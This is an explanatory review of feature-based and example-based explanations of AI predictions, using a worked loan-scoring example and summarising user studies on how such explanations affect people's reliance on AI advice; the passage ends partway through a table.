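# Example-based and feature-based explanations of AI predictions: effects on user reasoning and reliance

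## What do feature-based and example-based explanations show?

Machine-learning models use patterns in past cases to make predictions about new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay, which disease a scan shows, or whether a review is genuine. A modern model may have millions of interacting variables, and nobody can tell from them why it made a particular prediction. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make such predictions understandable. Some XAI methods describe a model as a whole, while others explain a single prediction. Loan officers and doctors are most likely to see these single-prediction, or "local", explanations, displayed beside the AI's advice.

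A feature-based explanation shows how much each feature of the input (an income, a word, a patch of an image) counted for or against the prediction, often as a bar chart. An example-based explanation shows other cases, real or constructed, that help explain the prediction. Chen, Liao and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) that most experiments on AI-supported decisions have used feature-based explanations, and far fewer have used examples.

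### One rejected loan

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with this rule:

score = 2 × income in $10,000s − 3 × missed payments + years in current job

If the score is 8 or more, the model predicts that the applicant will repay, and the lender approves the loan. One applicant earns $40,000, has missed one payment and has spent two years in her job. Her score is 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, so the lender rejects her application. A rule this short doesn't need an explanation method, but it lets readers check every figure by hand.

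A bar chart of her features requires a baseline, which here is the lender's average applicant. That applicant earns $50,000, has missed half a payment and has spent four years in the job, which gives a score of 10 − 1.5 + 4 = 12.5. Her income is one unit below the average and each unit adds 2 points, so her income bar is −2. She has missed half a payment more than the average applicant, which lowers her score by 1.5 points, and has spent two fewer years in the job, which lowers it by 2. The three bars add up to −5.5, the difference between her score of 7 and the average applicant's 12.5.

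An example-based explanation would instead show other cases alongside hers. The lender made loans to Borrowers A and B before it had the model, so it knows how those loans turned out.

| Case | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Model's decision | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | $40,000 | 1 | 2 | 7 | reject | not known |
| The applicant with a higher income | $45,000 | 1 | 2 | 8 | approve | none: an invented case |
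| Borrower A | $42,000 | 1 | 2 | 7.4 | reject | repaid |
| Borrower B | $38,000 | 1 | 3 | 7.6 | reject | defaulted |

The version of the applicant with a higher income is a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the case that the model would have classified differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea into XAI with another loan example, in which a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. Borrowers A and B are nearest-neighbour examples, which are past cases that closely resemble the applicant. For each of them, the table gives the model's decision and the ground-truth label (the correct answer). Borrower A is almost identical to the applicant, and the model would have been wrong about A. The bars and the counterfactual don't show whether the model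 is right or wrong about similar cases.

The lender could also write to her: "Your income and your time in your job are below the average for our applicants, and a missed payment lowered your score further." This gives roughly the same information as the bar chart, without the numbers.

### Where the bars come from

The bars for the lender's rule can be calculated directly from the rule. Most models offer no such rule, so explanation methods commonly treat the model as a black box and infer what matters from how its predictions change with its inputs. One of the most widely used is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by removing words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and obtains the model's prediction for each. It gives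 closer copies more weight using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts. Then it fits a simple linear formula to the weighted results, limited to a handful of features, and the formula's coefficients become the bars.

The formula only has to match the model near the case being explained, much as a straight line can match a curve at one point and miss it elsewhere. A feature that matters for one applicant may therefore matter little to the model overall, or vice versa. Local scores can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. The highest-scoring words in one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and are unrelated to religion.

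Researchers disagree about how stable the scores are. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get so little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting adds its own uncertainty, which users should not overlook. Wachter and colleagues found that local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

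SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, divides the prediction among the features in another way. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the idea from game theory, where a Shapley value is one player's share of a team's winnings. In SHAP, the features are the players. With no information about the applicant, the best guess at her score is the average prediction, 12.5. Learning her income moves the guess to 10.5, learning of the missed payment moves it to 9, and learning her time in the job moves it to 7. The three bars in the chart show these changes.

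With the lender's rule the steps come out the same in whatever order the facts arrive. In most models they do not. Let the rule take off 2 further points whenever an applicant has both an income under $45,000 and less than three years in the job, and fill in each unknown fact with its average. (That shortcut is exact only for linear models, but it will do to show the point.) If her income comes to light first, the penalty appears only when her job tenure does, and tenure seems to be to blame. In the opposite order, income seems to be. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each of the two features bears one point of the penalty, and the bars become −3 for income, −1.5 for the missed payment and −3 for years in the job. In general, the score of feature i is

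φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The second bracket is the step that feature i adds. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before it.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores sum to the actual prediction, an absent feature receives zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. Computing Shapley values exactly is slow because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice software estimates them.

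Bars can therefore mean different things. A local line fitted directly to the applicant's three numbers would return the rule's slopes of 2, −3 and 1, which make missed payments matter most. In the SHAP chart they matter least, because her record is only half a payment worse than the average. A slope describes how sensitive the score is to a change, while a SHAP value describes how far her actual figure has moved the score from a baseline that somebody chose. If the baseline is instead an applicant who was barely approved with $45,000, one missed payment and two years in the job, the bars become −1, 0 and 0, although neither she nor the model has changed.

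### Neighbours and prototypes

Finding a nearest neighbour sounds simpler, since the system measures the distance from the applicant to every past case and displays the closest. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between features. Chen and colleagues used it to retrieve two neighbours for each case and displayed them with the AI's prediction and the ground-truth label.

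Which borrowers the table shows depends on how distance is calculated. With income in units of $10,000, Borrower A is 0.2 from the applicant and Borrower B about 1.02. A third borrower, C, earned $40,000, had no missed payments and had spent two years in the job. C is at a distance of 1, so C would replace B in the table under this measure. Yet C scores 10 and the model approves C, because missed payments weigh heavily in the rule. The table above uses a distance that multiplies each difference by the rule's weights, which puts B closer than C, at about 1.08 compared with 3.

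In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) explained a neural network that estimated blood alcohol from a person's weight, sex, meal, drinks and hours of drinking. Their program generated many slightly altered versions of the query case and fitted a weighted linear model to the network's outputs, much as LIME did eleven years later. It then used the model's coefficients to decide which past drinkers counted as similar. Feature-based and example-based methods therefore overlapped from early on. Nugent and Cunningham also repeated a warning from earlier work that a case shown without further explanation can mislead. A user who sees that a similar case shares some feature with the query may take that feature as a reason for the prediction when it actually counted against it.

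Later methods measure the distance between the internal representations that a neural network computes for two cases, or between their feature scores. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, found no agreement on which works best. They note that distance between raw inputs reveals more about the data than about the model. People may also misread why two examples are similar. If both are red and round, a person may think the model matched them by colour when it used shape.

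A prototype is a case chosen as typical of a class, without reference to the applicant's file. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, look for prototypes that lie close to many cases of their own class and far from cases of other classes. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate and choose the set that minimises the sum of the number of cases not covered by any ball of their own class, the number of times a ball covers a case of another class, and a small penalty for each prototype used. On 7,291 images of handwritten digits, their method picked sevens both with and without a serif but avoided sevens that look like ones. It also picked many more zeros than ones, since people write zeros in more ways.

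The lender's prototype of a rejected applicant might earn $30,000, with two missed payments and one year in the job, for a score of 1. The applicant who scored 7 would learn from it what a clear rejection looks like, but very little about her own near miss. Some methods add "criticisms", which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes as data points that the prototypes represent badly. Others name the features that make the prototype typical, as *The Bayesian Case Model* (2015) does for each of its clusters. According to Poché and colleagues, most selection methods do not use the model, so they summarise the data rather than the model.

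### The smallest change that flips the prediction

A counterfactual comes from a search. Wachter and colleagues hold the model f fixed and look for a new input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, y′ the score it should reach and d a distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the original. The program raises λ until the prediction comes close enough to y′.

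As with neighbours, the choice of distance measure strongly affects which counterfactual is selected. For the loan applicant, squared Euclidean distance favours small changes to every feature at once: about $1,400 more income, a few more weeks in the job and a fifth of a missed payment fewer. The last change is impossible, since missed payments come in whole numbers. If the program may change missed payments only in whole numbers, and adds up the absolute changes instead of squaring them, the closest counterfactual changes only income, by $5,000, as shown in the table.

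Wachter and colleagues recommend absolute changes because these tend to leave most features untouched, so people can follow the explanation. They also divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data. If incomes among the lender's applicants typically varied by only $5,000 and job tenure by four years, another year in the job would count as the smaller change, and the applicant would read that she should have stayed longer rather than earned more.

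Their own trial shows that an unsuitable distance measure can give impossible results. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With unscaled squared distance, the search returned fractional and even negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, one student's grade average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4 to reach the target. When they scaled the features by their spread, the student needed an average of only 2.9, along with a higher exam score.

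There are usually several counterfactuals. For the loan applicant, one more year in the job or a clean payment record would also have been enough, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set is often more useful than the single closest one. Newer methods return ranges. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) distinguish point counterfactuals, such as an income of $45,000, from interval counterfactuals, which give a lower and an upper bound for each feature.

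### Real cases and invented ones

The label "example-based" thus covers quite different kinds of example. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, sorts them by how they compare with the case being explained. Similar examples share the case's features but may have any prediction, typical examples share its prediction but may have any features, and counterfactual examples have similar features but a different prediction.

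That scheme does not separate real cases with known outcomes from generated ones, a distinction that may matter most to someone deciding whether the AI is right. Borrower A was a real person who repaid a loan, whereas the applicant on $45,000 is a row of numbers that a search produced and has no outcome. The counterfactual shows that the model would have approved her on that income, but not whether she would then have repaid, or whether she will repay on her actual income. Wachter and colleagues say that such statements describe what the model "believes", which need not match reality. Real cases can also serve as counterfactuals. Borrower C, whom the model approves, is what researchers call a nearest unlike neighbour. But Poché and colleagues report that good ones are hard to find, because a dataset seldom contains a person who differs from the applicant in only one respect and by just enough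 to change the prediction.

In this respect, a counterfactual is closer to a bar chart than to a neighbour. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer. Feature scores generally don't, because they describe how the model reached its prediction. Fok and Weld contrast this with a maze, where an AI can show that a way out exists by highlighting a path that anyone can trace. No display could let people check a loan prediction this way, because the outcome lies in the future. Two neighbours with known outcomes provide some evidence from outside the model, but two borrowers are a very small sample.

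### Content and form

The content of an explanation (the features or cases it conveys) is separate from its form (such as a chart, a table or prose). The lender could present the three bars as a column of numbers or describe them in a sentence. It could show the counterfactual as two rows of a table or write, "If your income had been $45,000, we would have approved the loan." Chen and colleagues displayed LIME scores as bars for tabular data and as coloured highlights over the words of a biography.

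Nugent and Cunningham had already combined an example with information about features in one explanation. For a man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, their system showed his predicted blood alcohol level of 26 alongside the case of a real drinker whose measured level was 21. Below the two cases, the system used a template to generate sentences that ranked the features by importance and attributed the other man's lower level to his longer session and slightly smaller intake. Today a language model can write these sentences instead.

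If an experiment shows one group of users a bar chart and another group a counterfactual sentence, the explanations differ in both content and form, so either could cause a difference between the groups' results.

### Following the AI and overriding it

In experiments that test these formats, the AI usually advises and a person decides. Suppose the AI advises a loan officer to reject an applicant. If the officer rejects her but she would have repaid, that is overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. If the officer approves the loan but she would have defaulted, that is underreliance, which means rejecting the AI's advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

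Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that reliance, which is a behaviour, can diverge from trust, which is an attitude. For example, an officer may distrust a system but have to use it. Frequent agreement with a good model is not enough for appropriate reliance, because an officer can accept every recommendation without telling good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found the concept still fragmented, with three different views in use.

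Judging reliance in hindsight can cause confusion. Accepting advice that is right nine times out of ten may be sensible, but accepting it the one time it is wrong still counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice was correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was reasonable at the time.

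Complementary performance is a stricter standard. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, define it as team accuracy higher than that of both the human alone and the AI alone. If the officer judges 70 of 100 loans correctly and the model 80, a team score of 85 would be complementary. A team score of 78 would not, although it is eight more than the officer's own. According to Bansal and colleagues, earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the human and the team. In those cases, the officer would have been more accurate copying the model every time.

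## How is it measured whether an explanation helped?

Complementary performance is one of several tests of an explanation. Researchers also ask people to predict what a model will do, count the errors they make with its advice, and have them rate how much they trust or like the explanation. These tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation, so a claim that examples "work better" than feature charts means little unless the measure is specified.

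### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, participants see a case, usually with an explanation, and predict what the model will output. In a test of the lender's model, they might see Borrower A's income, missed payments and years in the job, and guess whether the model approves or rejects the loan. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) pairs this task with counterfactual simulation, in which the user changes a feature to get a different prediction. Some explanations reveal the model's output. For example, a sentence that begins "We would have approved the loan if" shows that the model rejected the applicant, so a fair test of that format has to use new cases.

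In forward simulation, participants score a point for predicting the model's output, whether or not that output is right. The model rejects Borrower A, who in fact repaid, so "reject" counts as the correct answer. A loan officer instead needs to notice that the model may be wrong about A before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers therefore call forward simulation a proxy task. It stands in for the real decision, and its value depends on how well its results carry over to that decision.

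### Two displays with the same accuracy

Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 studies, more than any other measure. Two further rates show what kinds of error lie behind it:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

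Suppose that the lender's AI gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loans, and that the lender tries out two displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 78 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Overreliance | 80% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 2.5% | 12.5% |

With display A, officers make 78 right decisions by following the AI and 4 by overriding it. With display B, they make 70 by following it and 12 by overriding it. Moving from A to B prevents eight errors of overreliance and adds eight of underreliance, so B is better if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, and worse if it does less.

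Which display costs more depends on the kind of errors the AI tends to make. Suppose a default costs the lender $10,000 and a lost customer costs $1,000. If the AI errs only by approving people who will default, and the officers' mistaken overrides only turn away people who would have repaid, the errors cost $162,000 with display A and $90,000 with display B. If the AI errs only by rejecting people who would have repaid, and the officers' mistaken overrides only approve people who will default, the errors cost $36,000 with display A and $108,000 with display B.

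How often people agree with the AI is an even weaker measure of whether an explanation helped than accuracy is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and whose advice people follow two-thirds of the time. People are right every time if they override exactly the wrong recommendations, but only a third of the time if all their overrides fall on right ones.

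A combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0% of the time) as with them (37.7%). The gain came from following right advice more often, and there was no sign that the explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

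### Taking the person's first judgement into account

An officer who would have made the same mistake alone counts as over-relying under the formula above, although the AI did not change her mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case on which person and AI agreed from the start. Most recent experiments therefore collect a judgement first, then reveal the advice and let the participant revise. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures for this design:

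relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals to switch to wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose the officers, judging alone, are right on 56 of the 80 loans that the AI gets right and on 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong. They then disagree with the AI on 38 loans, and the AI is right on 24 of those. Assume that officers never change an answer when the AI agrees with it. With display A, they switch to the AI's answer on 22 of the 24 and keep their own on 4 of the other 14, for a RAIR of 92% and an RSR of 29%. With display B, the RAIR is 58% and the RSR is 86%. Officers accept the remaining six wrong recommendations under both displays because they had made the same mistakes on their own.

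Real participants often behave more like the officers with display B. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects that included skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Much of this resistance to wrong advice was a general reluctance to change their minds. Berger and colleagues concluded that people relied on the AI too little and distinguished poorly between its right and wrong advice.

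An explanation format can also improve one measure while worsening the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a higher RAIR with examples than with feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR with examples than with no explanation.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When people using an AI outperform people working alone but not the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as relying too much.

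Their solution is to separate how often people side with the AI from how well they choose the occasions. They define the reliance level as

γ = Pr[ a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H ]

where a is the final decision, y_AI the AI's recommendation and y_H the person's own first judgement. It is the share of disagreements in which the AI prevails. They then compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both opinions, knows how likely each opinion is to be right, and picks the better one. The comparison uses four average scores:

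- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall.
- R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the ideal decision-maker's score if forced to side with the AI as often as the participants did.
- B is the participants' actual score.

The total loss then splits into two parts, each as a share of what the ideal decision-maker gains over the baseline:

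reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

For the 100 loans, R₀ is 80, the AI's own score. If we generously assume that the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal officer sides with the AI in 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%) and gets 94 loans right, missing only the six on which both opinions are wrong. Officers with display A side with the AI in 32 disagreements (84%), so they must accept at least eight wrong recommendations, which makes Rₘ 86. Officers with display B side with it in 16 (42%), so they must reject at least eight right ones, and Rₘ is again 86. Both groups actually score 82, so each has a reliance loss of 8/14 (57%) and a discrimination loss of 4/14 (29%).

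The errors differ in direction. Officers with display A rely on the AI too much, while those with display B rely on it too little, even though they still accept 40% of its wrong recommendations. A discrimination loss also needs a different remedy from a reliance loss. Telling officers to trust the AI more or less would not reduce a discrimination loss, but an explanation that showed which recommendations were doubtful might.

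Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. On the experiment's law-school admission test questions, participants did side with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this barely hurt their performance. It suffered far more because they sided with the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on copying it, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance.

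The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text, because the data don't show how often a given text is genuine. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the observed answers as fully knowable, which overstates what an ideal reader could achieve and can inflate the losses. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower bound, and reached the same conclusions.

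In a successor paper, *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) examine how much an explanation could help even in principle. They prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the case and the prediction, because software computed the explanation from those two things. The ideal reader also knows how cases, predictions and outcomes are related in general, which no loan officer does. Explanations can therefore help real people only by making up for information they fail to extract from the case themselves. Guo, Ustun and Hullman thus reject Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must let people verify the answer, because one that doesn't may still prompt someone to make better use of what they know.

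Their reanalysis of the hotel reviews suggests that such prompting can improve accuracy. Compared with no explanation, LIME heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and pairs of nearest neighbours by 8. Heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. In an experiment without such a sham explanation, researchers would attribute the whole gain to the explanations' content.

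### When preference and performance part ways

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants say how much they trust the system, how well they understand it or which version they prefer. These answers are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation.

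Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both the proxy task and the rating against real decisions. Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and gave two kinds of explanation. The inductive explanations were example-based and showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar. The deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, so they resemble feature-based explanations, although they gave no scores. Every participant who received explanations saw one kind for 12 plates and the other kind for the other 12.

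The first online experiment used forward simulation, in which 183 participants saw the true fat content and the explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. Their predictions were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. They trusted the example-based AI slightly more (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale) and found it less demanding to understand, and 62% said they would rather use it to assess the fat content of food.

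In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen of them had no AI and were right 46% of the time. Nineteen had its recommendations without explanations and reached 68%. The 65 who also saw explanations reached 74%, which is still no better than the AI alone. The two kinds of explanation led to similar accuracy overall, but not once the researchers separated right advice from wrong:

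| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI overall | 37% | 63% |

The 15-point difference on wrong advice was probably not due to chance, but the three-point difference on right advice could easily have been. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly after wrong advice had given the same answer as the AI. The overreliance rate was therefore 37% with examples and 52% with ingredient lists. Participants nonetheless preferred the lists, trusted them more and called them more helpful, whereas the majority in the proxy task had preferred examples. Most people now favoured the format with which they caught fewer errors, so a preference for written explanations over charts may not show that written explanations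 help more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost identical set-ups and obtained the same main results.

They suggest that the difference lies in effort, because people must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can just glance at it when judging a plate of food. To see how people reasoned, they asked 11 other people, mostly graduate students, to make the same real decisions while thinking aloud. These participants behaved like those in the proxy task, in that eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand. Many said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often when these came with examples, the opposite of the online result.

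Buçinca and colleagues think that talking about the explanations made people pay closer attention to them. If so, thinking aloud changes the behaviour it is meant to reveal, which could also affect the results of Chen and colleagues' later think-aloud study of intuition. But graduate students in a laboratory also differ from paid online workers in other ways, and 11 people are too few to settle the question.

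Asking people for a first judgement might also change their behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The third study in the 2024 reanalysis, by Fogliato and colleagues on re-arrest predictions, found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the recommendation immediately.

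### Scores that need no participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers mostly compare explanation methods by scores that software can calculate. For feature-based explanations, the usual score is correctness, or faithfulness, which measures how closely the highlighted features match what drives the model's predictions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more correct explanations lead to better understanding.

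Researchers showed 200 people wavy curves and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. A curve belonged to class A if it contained a particular peak and to class B if it contained a particular valley, but random bumps of similar size made these hard to find. A heat map highlighted part of each curve. For one group it covered the right place, and for three others the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would get 50% right.

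| Correctness of the heat map | Average forward simulation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Participants were clearly less accurate when the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold below which further errors do no more harm. But accuracy at 70% was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall. The study also had no group without a heat map, so it cannot show whether the less correct heat maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

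Averages hide how unevenly people benefited. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could say what distinguished the two classes, so people can succeed at forward simulation without being able to state the model's rule. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were even less informative. In the groups whose heat maps were 70% and 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 answers right, yet 40% and 37% of participants, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct heat maps.

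Developers score counterfactuals with metrics such as how few features they change or how close they stay to the original case. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such metrics with the opinions of 167 people, who rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Across all 85, only the "trust score" correlated with the average rating, and only modestly (0.31). It measures how much closer a counterfactual is to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

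The pattern also changed with the subject. For mushrooms, several metrics of the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, metrics such as the variety of the changed features correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease no metric stood out. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. That reading is uncertain because their answer scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. Combining metrics did not help much either. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations, and most of their statistical models predicted new ratings worse than guessing the average.

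The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, so it could reliably detect strong correlations but not moderate ones. Its results are evidence against using any of these metrics in place of asking people, but they don't show that the metrics are irrelevant. Even a metric that predicted ratings perfectly might lead to the wrong explanation being chosen for someone making a decision, because people in the food experiments preferred the format that left them more exposed to the AI's errors.

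## What do users correctly and wrongly infer from each kind of explanation?

The lender's bar chart shows that the applicant's income lowered her score by 2 points compared with the average applicant. It does not show how much a pay rise would add. A user who also infers the effect of a pay rise from the chart is reading too much into it, but would still get full marks on a test that covers only the effect of the applicant's current income.

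### Stated and unstated information

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested the two kinds of conclusion separately. The researchers showed predictions of someone's risk of a chronic disease to 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The rest saw explanations of a decision tree, which predicts by following a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was accurate, so any misreading came from the reader.

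Each participant saw four explanations. A feature importance chart ranked measurements by how much the model relied on them across all patients, unlike the lender's chart, which concerns one applicant. A decision surface showed how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied. The other two were a counterfactual and the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, one counterfactual was that a patient with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29 would have been at low risk. This implies that lowering BMI alone would not have been enough, but not that glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven measurements.

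| Explanation | Right about stated information | Recognised that information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Participants were least likely to notice missing information in the two formats they read best and rated easiest to understand. With the feature importance chart, people who wrongly claimed to know the missing information were more confident than those who recognised that it was missing. Participants also noticed gaps less often with decision trees than with logistic regression.

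Xuan and colleagues conclude that comprehensible explanations are more likely to mislead, but that is a broad claim to base on four formats, each with one unanswerable statement per model. Someone confused by counterfactuals may choose "cannot infer" out of doubt, which is marked wrong when the explanation gives the information and right when it doesn't. Prior knowledge may also have affected the answers. The unanswerable statement about the feature importance chart was that raising BMI and one other measurement would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, and many people already believe that about BMI. Individuals who understood more of the stated information also did not do clearly worse on the unstated information, and good and poor readers alike usually failed to notice that it was missing.

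### Reading advice into a chart

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and asked them to talk through their reasoning about Alex, an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit. A neural network had given him a score of 31, and he needed 50. Participants examined a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. With each explanation, they had to answer four questions, although no single explanation answers them all: which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what raising it would do, and what Alex could change to reach 50.

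All nine participants correctly read what each display showed directly, but they usually drew further conclusions from it. Four took the sign and size of a SHAP bar as evidence of what changing the feature would do. One of them reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex should raise them.

Seven people inferred from the counterfactual that the features it changed were the most important in the original prediction. Four worked out from the direction of the change whether the current value had helped or hurt, and one assumed the effect would continue if the feature changed further. All nine judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its ICE curve and expected other applicants' curves to show the same trends.

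The errors in these nine interviews came from sensible guesses about how an explanation works, though nine interviews are too few to show how common such errors are. The guess that a counterfactual names the most important features can be wrong. A clean payment record would have been enough to get the lender's applicant approved, so a counterfactual could name missed payments alone, even though they have the shortest bar in her SHAP chart.

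### The same bar with opposite effects

The shortcut of reading a negative bar as a reason to raise the value fails even for the lender's simple rule. The applicant's bar for missed payments is −1.5, but missing more payments would lower her score further. A reader could correct the shortcut by also checking whether her value is above or below average, because in a linear rule, a negative bar on a below-average value always means that raising the value helps.

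This guarantee does not hold for non-linear models. Suppose the lender adds a feature for the number of loan accounts, n, which contributes 4n − n² points, so that two accounts score highest. If equal numbers of applicants have zero, one, two, three and four accounts, the average contribution is 2 points. Because this feature does not interact with the others, its SHAP bar is its points minus 2.

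| Loan accounts | Points | SHAP bar | Effect of one more account |
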